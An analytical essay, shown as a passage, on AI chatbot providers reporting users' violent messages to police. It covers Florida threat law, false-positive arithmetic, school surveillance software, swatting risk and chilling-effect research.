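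None of these referrals would have stopped someone who meant to act that day. The woman in Lee County wrote "now", but the police still had to wait for Anthropic's review. The Korean and Palm Beach reports also passed through the FBI before they reached local officers. Moon writes that Anthropic reported the bomb threat immediately. If so, most of the eight days passed after Anthropic's report, and a faster review would hardly have helped.

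Providers say they report imminent threats, but their reports seem better suited to danger that builds over days or weeks. The Palm Beach case developed slowly enough for a detective to collect the texts and talk to the woman.

It was also the only case in which police had published evidence from outside the chat, and the only one that has ended in a guilty plea. Four cases are far too few to prove a pattern, but it makes sense that outside evidence and a guilty plea would go together. The woman in Palm Beach could show detectives what the man was already doing to her. A sheriff's office or a company headquarters has no such history with a stranger, so police have to look for a weapon or rely on what the stranger tells them at the door.

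In two of the four cases, Anthropic reported a threat against itself. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted by Common Dreams, has some sympathy for the company because it could face heavy liability if it stayed silent and a crime followed. He also expects that as AI companies become more hated, they will report more people whom the police shouldn't target.

### Does Florida's law on written threats cover a private chat?

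Prosecutors charged the woman in Lee County under section 836.10 of Florida's statutes. According to TechSpot, the law covers written or electronic threats of death, injury, a mass shooting or terrorism that a person sends or posts, but only if someone else may view them. The offence is a second-degree felony, punishable by up to 15 years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

Most of the law's terms easily fit a chat. A message to Claude is an electronic record that the user transmits to Anthropic's computers. A promise to shoot up a sheriff's office is also, at least on its face, the kind of threat the law describes. It is less clear whether another person may view the message.

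Claude isn't a person in law, so its reply doesn't make the message visible to anyone. But Anthropic's reviewers are people, and they can read a flagged conversation. On a literal reading of the law that's probably enough, because it apparently requires only that somebody else may see the message, whether or not the writer wants them to.

Such a reading would cover a great deal of private writing. Staff at a company that stores documents online may sometimes be able to open a customer's files, so a violent passage in a journal kept there could be a felony even if nobody ever read it. Guilt would also depend on the provider, because a user could type the same words for the same reason and break no law if the company had made it technically impossible for its staff to read chats. A court might avoid these results by requiring that the writer addressed the message to somebody, or at least expected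 somebody to read it.

The First Amendment is a bigger obstacle for prosecutors. Under *Counterman*, the speaker must at least have been aware of the risk that others would see a threat. Someone who really treats Claude as a diary isn't thinking of any reader. Prosecutors could point to Anthropic's privacy policy, which allows the company to share data with police to prevent serious harm. But if the user never read the policy, it shows only that she could have known this, and *Counterman* requires actual awareness.

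The messages may be better evidence of what she had in mind. "Last chance" sounds like an ultimatum, and Dellinger's quotation ends with an insult addressed to "you". That "you" could be the sheriff's office, which would suggest that she imagined an audience. She could also have been swearing at Claude, as the man in Namyangju was, or at nobody in particular.

Later defendants will find the diary explanation harder to use, because the sheriff announced that users are "never truly anonymous" and the national technology press covered the story. A user who types a similar threat next year is more likely to know that a stranger might read it, and prosecutors will be able to prove that knowledge more easily.

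The Palm Beach case doesn't answer the question, because the man pleaded guilty and had also been texting the woman directly. If the Lee County case ends in a plea too, it won't produce a ruling either. Moon reports that Korean police were similarly unsure whether their own law let them charge a man who had made his threats to a chatbot and hadn't posted them publicly. The wording of section 836.10 probably covers a private chat, but a conviction should still require proof that the user knew someone might read the message and take it seriously.

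### Why the known cases are a poor guide to the rest

OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals in one quarter. Boguslaw reports that Anthropic has also begun routinely reporting threats to police departments across the United States. The few cases journalists have described can only be a small part of the total, and they aren't a random sample.

The known cases may make referrals look more likely to end in a charge than they really are. An arrest usually leaves a public record that a reporter can find, but a police visit without an arrest often leaves nothing that anyone outside the police will read. The San Francisco case is known only because the Standard obtained a police report, and it involved a tactical unit outside a block of flats, which is hard to conceal.

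People a provider has reported by mistake also have good reasons to say nothing. Someone questioned by police over a joke may not want an employer or partner to hear about it, and may not know that a chatbot company was involved if the officers don't tell them.

Successful referrals are just as hard to recognise. If a police visit frightens a man into giving up a plan to attack his colleagues, he then looks like a harmless man whom the police bothered for nothing. Providers could at least ask the police what came of each report, and publish how often officers found a weapon, made an arrest, arranged treatment or closed the case. Those figures would be a big improvement, but nobody could use them to tell people whom a visit deterred from people who were never dangerous.

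Decisions to stay silent have the same problem in reverse. The Tumbler Ridge decision became public because the user went on to kill people. If OpenAI bans someone over violent messages without calling the police, and the person never hurts anyone, the decision doesn't make the news. To judge the June 2025 decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar accounts the reviewers saw that year. Reporting two would have been an easy choice, but reporting 5,000 would have sent the police to thousands of people who were never going to hurt anyone.

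## How many harmless people would be reported for each real danger found?

Very few chatbot users intend violence, so even an accurate system can report more harmless people than dangerous ones. An invented example shows how.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and 10 of them intend to hurt someone. The base rate, the share of users who intend violence, is then one in 100,000. An automated detector flags 90% of the dangerous users and 0.1% of the rest. Staff read every flagged conversation and report 80% of the flagged dangerous users to the police, along with 2% of the flagged harmless ones.

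| Stage | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 10 | 999,990 |
| After the detector | 9 | About 1,000 |
| After human review | About 7 | 20 |

The police receive reports on 27 people, of whom 20 are harmless, or nearly three for each real danger. About three dangerous users go unreported, because the detector misses one and the reviewers dismiss two.

Together, the detector and the reviewers report 72% of dangerous users and 0.002% of harmless ones to the police, so a report multiplies the odds that a user is dangerous by 36,000. Those odds start at one to 100,000, so they rise only to about 0.36 to one. A reported user is still probably harmless, since about 2.8 harmless users are reported for each dangerous one.

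Some of the assumptions are optimistic. Reviewers read the same text as the detector, so they may well misjudge the same harmless chats. The 90% figure also assumes that dangerous users type something revealing. About a third of the attackers and near-attackers in the Secret Service study left no known hint. If the same share of dangerous users typed nothing revealing, the detector would flag about six of the ten.

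### What happens when the numbers change

The next table keeps everything else in the example fixed and gives the number of harmless people referred for each dangerous one.

| Dangerous users per million | Reviewers refer 0.5% of harmless flagged users | Reviewers refer 2% | Reviewers refer 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 28 | 139 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 3 | 14 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

A provider can train its reviewers, give them more of the conversation and allow them more time, but it can't choose the base rate, which nobody knows. If it only tells reviewers to be stricter about what they refer, they'll refer fewer harmless people but dismiss more dangerous ones.

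With a billion users, every number in the original example is a thousand times larger. The ratio of harmless to dangerous people reported stays the same, but police receive reports on 20,000 harmless people, and 2,800 dangerous ones go unreported. Reviewers have to check about a million flagged users, which takes 84,000 hours of reading at five minutes each.

Briefly's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025. With that audience, OpenAI's 200 referrals in a quarter amount to one for every four million users. The invented system would have made nearly 22,000 referrals.

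OpenAI must refer harmless users far less often than the invented system does, since it makes about a hundredth as many referrals in total. That total doesn't show what share of the referrals were mistaken or how many dangers OpenAI missed. If 10 users in a million intended violence, there would be 8,000 of them, and 200 referrals would have found 2.5% of them even if all were correct. If OpenAI does find most users who intend violence, they must be much rarer than in the example.

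### When is a referral worth the risk?

A provider has to decide about one user at a time. Let *p* be the chance that this user is sincere, *B* the net benefit of referring a sincere user, and *C* the harm of referring a harmless one. A referral has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*C*. It does more good than harm when

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

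If the benefit of referring someone who is sincere equals the harm of referring someone who isn't, the provider should refer anyone who is more likely sincere than not. If the benefit is nine times the harm, a 10% chance that the person is sincere is enough.

*B* is less than the value of a life because some people who sincerely mean to kill never try, and the police can't stop everyone who does. Suppose that a short, polite visit to a harmless person counts as 1 unit of harm and a killing as 1,000, and that a fifth of sincere users would go on to kill. If the police can prevent half of those killings, *B* is 100. If they can prevent only one in 50, *B* is 4. The table shows how sure the provider would need to be in each case.

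| | A mistake means a short visit (*C* = 1) | A mistake means weeks in custody (*C* = 50) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police can prevent half of the killings | 1% | 33% |
| Police can prevent one in 50 | 20% | 93% |

The police could do a lot in the Palm Beach case. According to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a deputy who read the chats thought they showed repeated rehearsal and planning, not vague venting. Officers checked that the woman was safe, and they could charge the man with a crime because of his texts to her. In San Francisco, officers had only a company's summary of a message, so a referral could achieve less even if the man had been serious.

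*B* can also be negative. If a visit would only provoke someone who is about to attack, and the police have no power to detain them, a referral does harm however sure the provider is of the danger. That is a reason to warn the police of this risk and let them plan their approach, though the provider can't know what they'll do.

Each weak referral makes the strong ones less useful, so *B* falls as the provider refers more people. The rule gives strange results if *B* is treated as fixed. Somebody might reasonably count a killing as equal to a million awkward visits instead of 1,000. If the police prevent half of the killings, the threshold then falls to about one in 100,000. That is the base rate in the invented example, so the provider would be close to referring every user, whatever they had written. In practice the police couldn't visit a million people, and the serious cases would get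 lost among the rest. *C* should also include the loss when other users stop confiding in the chatbot.

A group of referrals can also do more good than harm overall even if some of them aren't justified. Suppose that eight of the 27 people in the example each had an 80% chance of being dangerous, and the other 19 each had a 4% chance. If *B* is ten times *C*, the threshold is 9%. The 27 referrals would do more good than harm overall, but the provider would do better to leave out the 19 people below the threshold. Disrupted plots therefore don't show that a provider's weakest referrals were justified.

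The same rule requires much less evidence for asking a question. Asking the user who wrote the ex-partner message what they mean might do a thousandth of a unit of harm if it annoys them, and 1 unit of good if they are serious. Asking is then justified if the chance that they are serious is above about 0.1%, which it surely is. For the boss remark, the chance is probably below 0.1%, so even a question isn't worth asking. Closing a chat or pausing an account harms the user more than a question but far less than a police visit, so it should require more evidence than a question and less than a police report.

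### What monitoring in schools has found

American schools have done something similar for years. Thousands of districts use programs such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, which scan what students write on school accounts and devices for signs that they might hurt themselves or others. Lurye (2025) investigated the results for the Associated Press in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*.

In Lawrence, Kansas, the monitoring software Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework. The software flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also mistook photographs from a photography class for nudity and deleted them from the students' online storage, and the school called the students to the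 principal's office. Some had kept copies, which showed that the alarm was false. The district later adjusted the settings.

Two false alarms for every real issue is far better than the hypothetical detector's 111. But Gaggle looked for several kinds of problem, most of them more common than planned violence, and an alert could identify a real issue without anyone being in danger. Officials said the program had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even if all of these came within the same ten months, they were probably less than a tenth of the alerts. Detecting them is still a serious benefit, and a board member defended the program as a trade "for the greater good".

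Figures from Polk County, Florida, allow a rough check on how often such software flags students. The district has more than 100,000 students, and its school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. If each alert was about a different student, about 0.12% of students were flagged each year, close to the 0.1% in the invented example. But some alerts were about mental-health crises, so the figures don't measure false alarms about violence.

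Lurye found that the companies do not publish their false-alarm rates, so the public learns them only where a school keeps its own count. Those records can be hard to get. Nine current and former Lawrence students sued the district in August 2025 over the monitoring. *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026) reports that the district switched from Gaggle to a similar service, ManagedMethods, without announcing it, then took months to answer student journalists' requests for documents. A federal judge found that the district had not acted in good faith and ordered it to pay more than $113,000 towards the students' legal fees. The main case is due for a jury trial in January 2027.

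None of these figures shows how many dangerous students the software missed. A district can count the alerts it dismisses, but it learns of a missed danger only after an incident, and sometimes it doesn't find out even then.

### Children arrested over jokes

In August 2023 a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee was chatting with classmates through her school email account. They had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, which she isn't. When a friend asked about her plans for Thursday, she wrote that they would kill all the Mexicans. Gaggle, software that monitors school accounts, flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning.

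Her parents say in their lawsuit that officers interrogated and strip-searched her and didn't let her parents speak to her until the next day. Her mother says the girl spent the night in a cell. A court confined her to her home for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation. Two years later, she was still terrified of meeting one of the officers who had arrested her.

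The remark was offensive, and it named a group and a day. A reader who saw only that line could reasonably worry, but the lines just above it showed that it was a response to teasing. Tennessee had also passed a law that year requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately, which leaves little time to read the rest of a chat. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had misused the product, which is meant to catch problems before they become police matters. He said he wished the school had treated the remark as a "teachable moment".

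A Florida case is closer to what chatbot providers do. A teenage girl joked about school shootings in a private story on Snapchat. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. That was fast enough to stop a real attack, but it left almost no time to find out whether she was joking.

### How often do alerts lead to police contact?

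*Hidden Harms* (2022), by the Center for Democracy & Technology, reports that 44% of teachers in a 2022 survey said monitoring had led to police contacting students. The centre campaigns for digital rights and opposes much of this monitoring. According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, the 44% figure is for teachers whose schools used the software, and the survey covered 1,008 teachers and 860 students.

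The 44% is a share of teachers, not of alerts or students, so one police visit to one student could lead dozens of teachers at a large school to answer yes. The survey does show that police contact is a familiar result of monitoring, and the way schools set up their alerts helps to explain why. Among teachers whose schools monitored students outside school hours, 37% said the police received after-hours alerts directly.

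LA School Report describes one such arrangement, in which flags from a program called GoGuardian went automatically to school police, including on nights and weekends. If nobody reviews the alerts before they reach the police, about 1,000 harmless people would be reported in the invented example, instead of 20. Parents may also learn of a flag only after the school has contacted the police, as LAist reports happened to a parent of one ninth grader.

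A review doesn't help if the police act before it is finished. In October 2025, an AI camera system in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun. A school officer checked the alert and found no threat, but the principal had already called the police (Ray and Boitey, 2026, *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns*). Officers pointed guns at the 16-year-old, made him kneel and handcuffed him.

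He and three other students sued in November 2026. They allege that officers searched and handcuffed all four, although someone had already cancelled the alert (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The district had connected the system to more than 7,000 cameras. School cameras film guns so rarely that even a tiny error rate would make most alerts false.

Identifying a shape on camera is a different problem from recognizing a joke, but a chatbot provider could make the same mistake in passing on what it knows. If it reports a user to the police and learns an hour later that the violent passage was part of a novel, it needs a way to withdraw the report, and the withdrawal has to reach any officers already on their way.

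### Who bears more of the mistakes?

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose the invented detector wrongly flags 0.3% of one group, which makes up a tenth of users, and only 0.08% of everyone else. The overall rate is still about 0.1%, but that group accounts for roughly 30% of the false flags.

Surveys suggest that monitoring affects some students more than others. In the 2022 survey, 31% of LGBTQ+ students said that the police or another adult had contacted them or someone they knew over concerns about a crime, compared with 19% of other students. K-12 Dive reports that 55% of Hispanic students, 48% of Black students and 41% of White students said their school had disciplined them or someone they knew of because of monitoring. The whole survey included 860 students, so the gap between Black and White students could be partly due to chance.

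Students with disabilities also seem more likely to be contacted by the police after a flag. Education Week (2023) reports that special education teachers were more likely than other teachers to know of a student this had happened to. So were teachers at schools that receive Title I money, federal funding for schools with many low-income pupils. LAist reports that schools sometimes discipline students for how they react to a flag rather than for what they wrote. A student who panics or shouts when questioned could get into trouble over a false alarm.

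These surveys don't establish that the software makes more errors about some groups, because the schools may be monitoring those groups more. Ray and Boitey cite a 2025 study that found more surveillance technology in large urban high schools with many minority and low-income students. *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* (Hurkadli and Stewart, 2026) notes that students with disabilities are monitored disproportionately. More monitoring produces more false alarms even if the error rate is the same for everyone, though it might also catch more real problems.

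Chatbot providers scan everybody, so unequal exposure matters less for them and unequal error rates matter more. They don't seem to have published error rates by dialect, disability or mental illness, but the rates probably differ. A classifier trained mostly on standard English may treat a violent phrase as a threat when it is a friendly insult in another dialect, and a reviewer who doesn't speak the dialect may not correct the mistake. Someone whose disability makes them write bluntly may leave out the softening words that mark a joke.

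Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of hurting someone they love, which horrify them. A user who describes these thoughts to a chatbot every night shows two of the usual warning signs, naming a target and returning to the subject, but has no desire to act on the thoughts. Reviewers who don't know about the condition may report someone who was asking for help.

A provider could measure some of these errors before it refers anyone to the police. It could give reviewers a mix of worrying chats and harmless ones from different groups of users, then compare how often they misjudge each group's harmless chats. Ray and Boitey want school vendors to publish error rates and submit to outside testing before a district buys their products, so that no district discovers its false-positive rate "on a live student". The same requirements make sense for a system that can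 send police to an adult's home.

### Could someone use a chatbot to send police to another person's home?

Swatting means making a false report of an emergency so that armed police rush to somebody's home. After OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might refer users to the police, Al-Sibai asked in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* how the company would stop people from impersonating someone else and typing threats to ChatGPT. OpenAI had not replied when the article appeared. Swatting someone this way has not been documented, but it would be easy to attempt. A controlling former partner may still know the victim's password, or a classmate may find a laptop unlocked.

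The low error rates in the invented example would not protect against swatting, because they describe ordinary harmless users, whose jokes and complaints only sometimes look like plans. A swatter wants to convince a reviewer, so they would write something as close as possible to the gun message, with a name, a weapon and a day. Such a message could meet every criterion for a serious threat without coming from the person it appears to come from.

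Account details don't prove who was typing. An IP address identifies an internet connection that a whole household may share, and an email address may belong to the victim. A provider can look for a sign-in from a new device, a recent password change or a sudden change in how the user writes. It should also tell the police that it has identified an account, not a person, so that officers can ask who else uses the computer before they treat the account holder as a suspect.

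### Does a referral have to end in an arrest?

Defenders of referrals can fairly reply that reporting someone to the police need not lead to an arrest. Officers can telephone, visit, talk to the family or decide to do nothing. The man in Namyangju explained himself at the door and the police closed the case. The San Francisco man had not been arrested or charged when his story came out. The studies Daviess reviews found that American school threat-assessment teams also handle most threats without police or courts.

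But those teams investigate first, whereas a provider hands over the case before anyone has spoken to the user. Depending on the local police and law, a mistaken referral might lead to a ten-minute conversation or a night in a cell, and the provider can't control which.

The rare bad outcomes can account for most of the harm. Suppose that 15 of the 20 harmless people in the invented example get a short visit, counted as 1 unit of harm. Four go through a frightening search, counted as 5, and one spends weeks in custody, counted as 50. The average harm is then 4.25 units. At that average, the provider needs to be 4% sure that someone is a real danger before referring them if the police can prevent half of the killings, and 52% sure if the police can prevent only one in 50.

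Medical help can be coercive as well. Polk County's nearly 500 alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, or about one for every seven alerts. These took place under the Baker Act, a Florida law that lets the authorities have people examined against their will if they pose a risk to themselves or others. Hospitalization may have saved some of these children from suicide. But Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, told Lurye that many children remember such examinations as traumatic and damaging.

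Police visits are probably most dangerous for people who are already in crisis. Al-Sibai reports that many of OpenAI's critics feared armed officers would make such crises worse, and cites a man police killed in 2025 after he developed delusions involving a chatbot. One death doesn't show how often this happens, and no provider has published what happened after its referrals, but the death does mean that *C* can be as large as the harm a referral is meant to prevent. Where a town has a crisis team of mental-health workers, a provider that isn't sure could ask the police to send that team, and say plainly in the referral that the user may only have been venting.

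## Does the chance of being reported change what people say?

The arithmetic so far covers only the people a provider reports or misses. Referrals can also change what other users type, because people read about them in the news. Lawful users may censor themselves, an example of a chilling effect. Troubled users may stop confiding in the chatbot and get no help anywhere else. People who intend violence may move to a tool that nobody monitors, such as a model on their own computer. Not reporting could also do harm, if people lose trust in a company that learns of a planned murder from a chat and does nothing.

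### Wikipedia after the surveillance disclosures of 2013

Because nobody can count the questions people decide not to ask, researchers can instead look for a fall in traffic after the public learns it may be watched. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents Edward Snowden had leaked about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether Wikipedia's readers then avoided topics that might look suspicious.

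Penney chose 48 English-language articles that matched terrorism keywords on a government list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which came to about 81 million. To check that the topics worried people, he asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring them. On a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), the average was 2.62. That is below the midpoint, so respondents on average leaned slightly against avoiding the topics, though Penney treats the result as a sign that people would stay away.

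To analyze the traffic, Penney used an interrupted time series. He fitted one straight line to the monthly views before the disclosures and another to those after them, then checked whether the second line started lower or had a different slope. He left the article on Hamas out of most of his analysis because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic. Views of the other 47 articles immediately fell by just under 25%. Their total monthly views had been rising by about 41,000 each month before the disclosures, and fell by about 26,000 each month afterwards.

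Traffic to the whole of English Wikipedia also fell by 15% that June, so part of the drop was unrelated to terrorism. The table subtracts that fall. The last row is a comparison group of articles about government security agencies, which Penney expected to worry readers much less.

| Articles | Immediate fall | Fall beyond Wikipedia's 15% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 47 on terrorism | Just under 25% | About 10% |
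| The 30 most sensitive of these | About 26% | About 11% |
| 23 on domestic security | About 19% | About 4% |

Penney's counts left out people who read Wikipedia on phones. The ed17 and Tony1 (2014) reported in *Wikipedia's traffic statistics understated by nearly one-third* that this gap affected the standard statistics for individual articles. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises Penney's care but points out that desktop views were already declining as readers switched to phones. A gradual switch explains a slow decline better than a sudden drop. But Penney's 15% for Wikipedia as a whole included phones, so subtracting it from a desktop figure isn't an exact comparison.

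Harsher criticism came after the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA and used Penney as an expert. The US Department of Justice hired a statistician to answer him. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, looked at the 48 articles one by one and found that 35 had their busiest month before May 2013, so the disclosures can't have started their decline. He also objected that Penney's model assumes a single change in June 2013, so it will tend to find one there even if traffic began falling earlier. For the 47 articles together, the busiest month was April, when two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon. Many people probably looked up bombs and terrorism that month, and their interest would have faded by the summer even without Snowden's disclosures.

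In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, Penney (2019) answered that total views are more reliable than views of single articles, which fluctuate from month to month. He added that the four articles Salzberg had singled out, on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, were among those survey respondents had rated least sensitive. The four most sensitive articles, all about bombs or explosives, gained readers until June and then lost them abruptly. That pattern also partly fits the Boston explanation, since views of one of the four nearly tripled in April. Penney replaced the April figure with the average of March and May and still found a drop in June.

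Salzberg's own count gives Penney some support, because 37 of the 48 articles peaked in the 17 months before the disclosures and 11 in the 15 months after them. If the peaks had been spread evenly, about 25 would have come before the disclosures. Interest in these topics probably did fall around then, but the date is uncertain because 18 of the articles peaked between January and April 2013. Salzberg also extended the counts to 2018 and found no lasting decline.

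The courts will no longer settle this question, because the lawsuit ended in February 2023 when the Supreme Court denied Wikimedia's petition, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*. Penney's study makes a chilling effect plausible, but a fall of about a tenth is a better guess at its size than a quarter, and news from Boston may explain part of that tenth.

### Do chatbot users hold back?

Fear of the police could do more to deter people from telling a chatbot they want to hurt a brother than from reading about bombs on Wikipedia, because a chat contains the user's own words and usually belongs to an account. But a chatbot replies, and people may accept more risk for a sympathetic answer than for an encyclopedia article.

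Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. Of these, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average the users doubted that their own would stay private. Even so, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 13% a legal question.

The survey measured only what users had disclosed, so it can't show whether worries about privacy made them keep other things back. A man who asks ChatGPT about his blood pressure may still never mention that he has thought about hurting his father.

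Tran and colleagues also gave each user 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations. The scenarios varied the recipient, such as a hospital, a technology company or a government agency, and the purpose, such as advertising or fighting terrorism. Neither made a detectable difference to how acceptable users found the sharing. Users did care whether they had consented, whether the conversations were anonymous and whether personal details had been removed first.

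Covert reporting does badly on all of these. The user doesn't agree to the particular disclosure, and the police need to know who the user is. But none of the scenarios involved disclosure to save a particular person from an attack, and many people would surely make an exception for that. The survey also came out in August 2025, the same month OpenAI described its police referrals, so few of the users surveyed can have had those referrals in mind.

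A chilling effect could take away something people value. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, a 2026 study of how students learn about privacy while using a chatbot, quotes one student who types long messages to ChatGPT when overwhelmed, "to feel like I'm telling someone". The student had shared fears that would be hard to tell even a close friend. Another student had noticed friends and relatives using chatbots like a therapist. These two accounts don't show how common such use is.

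Self-censorship can also put people in danger. Suppose the former partner in the ex-partner message receives threats and wants to paste them into a chatbot to ask how serious they are. If she has heard that violent messages get reported to the police, she may decide not to ask because she worries the system will think she wrote the threats.

### Would troubled people stop asking for help?

Therapists have faced this problem for decades. Since the *Tarasoff* case in California, many American states have required them to act when a patient seriously threatens somebody. Psychotherapy survived the ruling, though some observers had expected it to ruin the profession, and courts elsewhere adopted the rule and extended it to other health workers. But the profession could survive even if some of the most dangerous patients stayed away or kept quiet, and the question here is about those patients.

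In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards looked for the effects of these rules in homicide figures. States introduced their rules in different years. Some required a warning, some only allowed one, and some had no rule. Edwards used a fixed-effects model, which usually compares the change in homicides in each state after a new law with the change over the same years in states whose law stayed the same. This prevents a state that has always been violent from distorting the result, and removes national trends that affect every state alike.

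Edwards found that mandatory duties to warn raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or about 5%. Homicide rates are normally per 100,000 people, so a state of ten million would have about 40 more killings a year. His explanation is that patients who know about the duty may avoid treatment that would have prevented violence. The result remained when he changed the model and when he ran falsification tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

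The result is disturbing, but there are reasons for doubt. The study compared laws with homicides and didn't observe any patients. If avoided treatment explains the whole increase, roughly one killing in 20 in the states with a mandatory duty happened because the law deterred someone from getting effective help. That seems like a lot, given how few patients are likely to know their state's law. Therapists could also have contributed, for example by turning away patients who frightened them or by not asking about violence. Or the states that adopted a mandatory duty may have been changing in some other way that the model didn't account for.

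It's also hard to say which states have a mandatory duty. Edwards counted 33 in a survey of the laws, while a 2002 review counted 27. Edwards included states whose courts had only said they would follow *Tarasoff* if a suitable case came up. A therapist in such a state might reasonably have behaved as if the duty already existed, but Edwards's decision to include these states affects the study's comparison.

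Edwards's result applies only loosely to chatbots. Professional treatment can reduce violence, but nobody knows whether talking to a chatbot does, and a chatbot that keeps agreeing with an angry user could make things worse. A user who gives up on the chatbot might see a therapist instead, which would be better. Edwards also found the effect for mandatory duties, while most police referrals by American chatbot providers are so far voluntary.

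Other differences make the problem worse for chatbots. A therapist can explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session, get to know the patient and judge whether a violent sentence is out of character. A chatbot user may learn about referrals from a headline, with no one to ask what it means for them. Chatbots also have so many users that even a tiny change in who asks for help would affect many people. Edwards's 5% is a good reason to check whether referrals by chatbot companies drive away the people they are supposed to catch, though it is not an estimate of that effect.

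### Where could a dangerous user go?

Users worried about being reported can easily switch chatbots, because anyone with a reasonably powerful computer can download a model and run it at home, where no provider or reviewer sees the conversation. Some of these models come without the training that makes others refuse. Someone planning an attack who switched to one would lose a chatbot that might have argued against it and a provider that might have reported them to the police.

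There is some evidence that privacy concerns make people switch models. Tran and colleagues cite research on medical and journalistic organisations that chose open models, which they can run themselves, to avoid exposing data about patients or sources. A person planning a murder has a stronger reason to switch than these lawful users do, but may be less careful.

The Tumbler Ridge attacker used a second account on the same product even after a ban had shown her that OpenAI was watching, though a ban is not the same as a police visit. Other users have kept typing threats despite the publicity. The man in Namyangju threatened Anthropic in November 2026, weeks after the Florida arrest made international news. He may not have heard about it, or he may have been too angry to care.

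Penney's study has a related gap, because he couldn't tell whether people who stopped reading the Wikipedia articles found the same information elsewhere. If some did, the surveillance news changed where they read without reducing how much they read. A provider has the same difficulty, because a user who leaves for another model looks the same as one who has calmed down.

Publicity about referrals is therefore most likely to drive away people who plan ahead, while impulsive or despairing people stay. If three of the 10 dangerous users in the invented example had moved to a private model, the provider would report about five dangerous users instead of seven, but the same number of harmless people. It would then report about four harmless people for each dangerous one, up from about three.

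If harmless users stop making violent jokes for fear of being reported, reviewers will have fewer jokes to misread, and the provider will make fewer mistaken referrals. A provider that measured only those referrals could confuse this chilling effect with better detection.

### What do people want providers to do?

Polls in Canada after Tumbler Ridge found strong support for reporting. Angus Reid Institute's *Banning children under 16 from social media platforms widely supported by parents* (2026) covers a March survey of 4,005 Canadian adults on whether the law should require companies like OpenAI to report users who discuss illegal or potentially illegal topics. Of those surveyed, 32% said yes, even for potentially illegal activity, and another 45% said yes, but only for illegal activity.

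Together that is 77%, but the question wasn't limited to violence, so it could cover someone asking about drugs or pirated films. The narrower answer is also less useful than it sounds, because a provider usually can't tell whether a user has broken the law, and a person can discuss a shooting in alarming detail without committing a crime. Some of the 45% may have thought they were choosing a rule that would have caught the Tumbler Ridge attacker, although it might not have.

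The Logic, a Canadian business news site, asked its subscribers a better question, whether chatbot companies should be required to report suspected imminent violence, and also found 77% support. Nearly all of those supporters had reservations about trusting the companies with their privacy. Subscribers to a business publication aren't typical Canadians, but their answers show that the same person can want reporting and distrust the companies that would do it.

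A company can clearly damage trust by staying silent, particularly after people have died, but it's harder to say whether reporting would restore it. People answering a poll are probably thinking of a killer's account, and few will picture a stranger reading their own. Someone could support mandatory reporting and still delete a bitter sentence about a brother-in-law. To find out, a poll would have to ask people both what the company should do about other users and what they would stop typing themselves.

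### A warning, a published rule or a rumour

If Wikipedia's readers did avoid certain articles, they were reacting to the news of the NSA's programmes in June 2013 rather than to the programmes themselves, which had already been running in secret. The effect of referrals on chatbot users likewise depends on what those users believe about referrals, even if those beliefs are wrong.

A fake screenshot can give people a false idea of their chance of being reported. A post that spread widely on X claimed that Anthropic had banned a Claude user, and included a message saying the company had also reported the user to the authorities. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic* reports that the company said the message wasn't real and denied banning legitimate accounts.

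Readers had little chance of spotting the fake, because Anthropic does ban people and has reported some to the police. The one clue was the notice itself, since Cheon and colleagues found that Anthropic is among the companies whose policies don't mention telling users about a referral. But hardly anybody reads those policies, and when a company says so little about its real procedure, it is easy for somebody to invent one.

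Publishing the reporting threshold would help with this. Geist (2026) argues that companies should be required to disclose their standards for going beyond a flag or a ban, and to publish yearly totals of their referrals to governments and the police. If users knew the threshold and how rare referrals are, most could safely stop worrying about jokes. People who had never thought about police reports might become more cautious at first, but they would be reacting to a small, real risk rather than a rumour.

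A published rule also helps people who want to avoid a referral, which is a reason to keep the details of the scanning secret, such as which phrases are flagged. Publishing the general standard helps them little, since anyone planning an attack can already guess that naming a victim and a date could get them reported.

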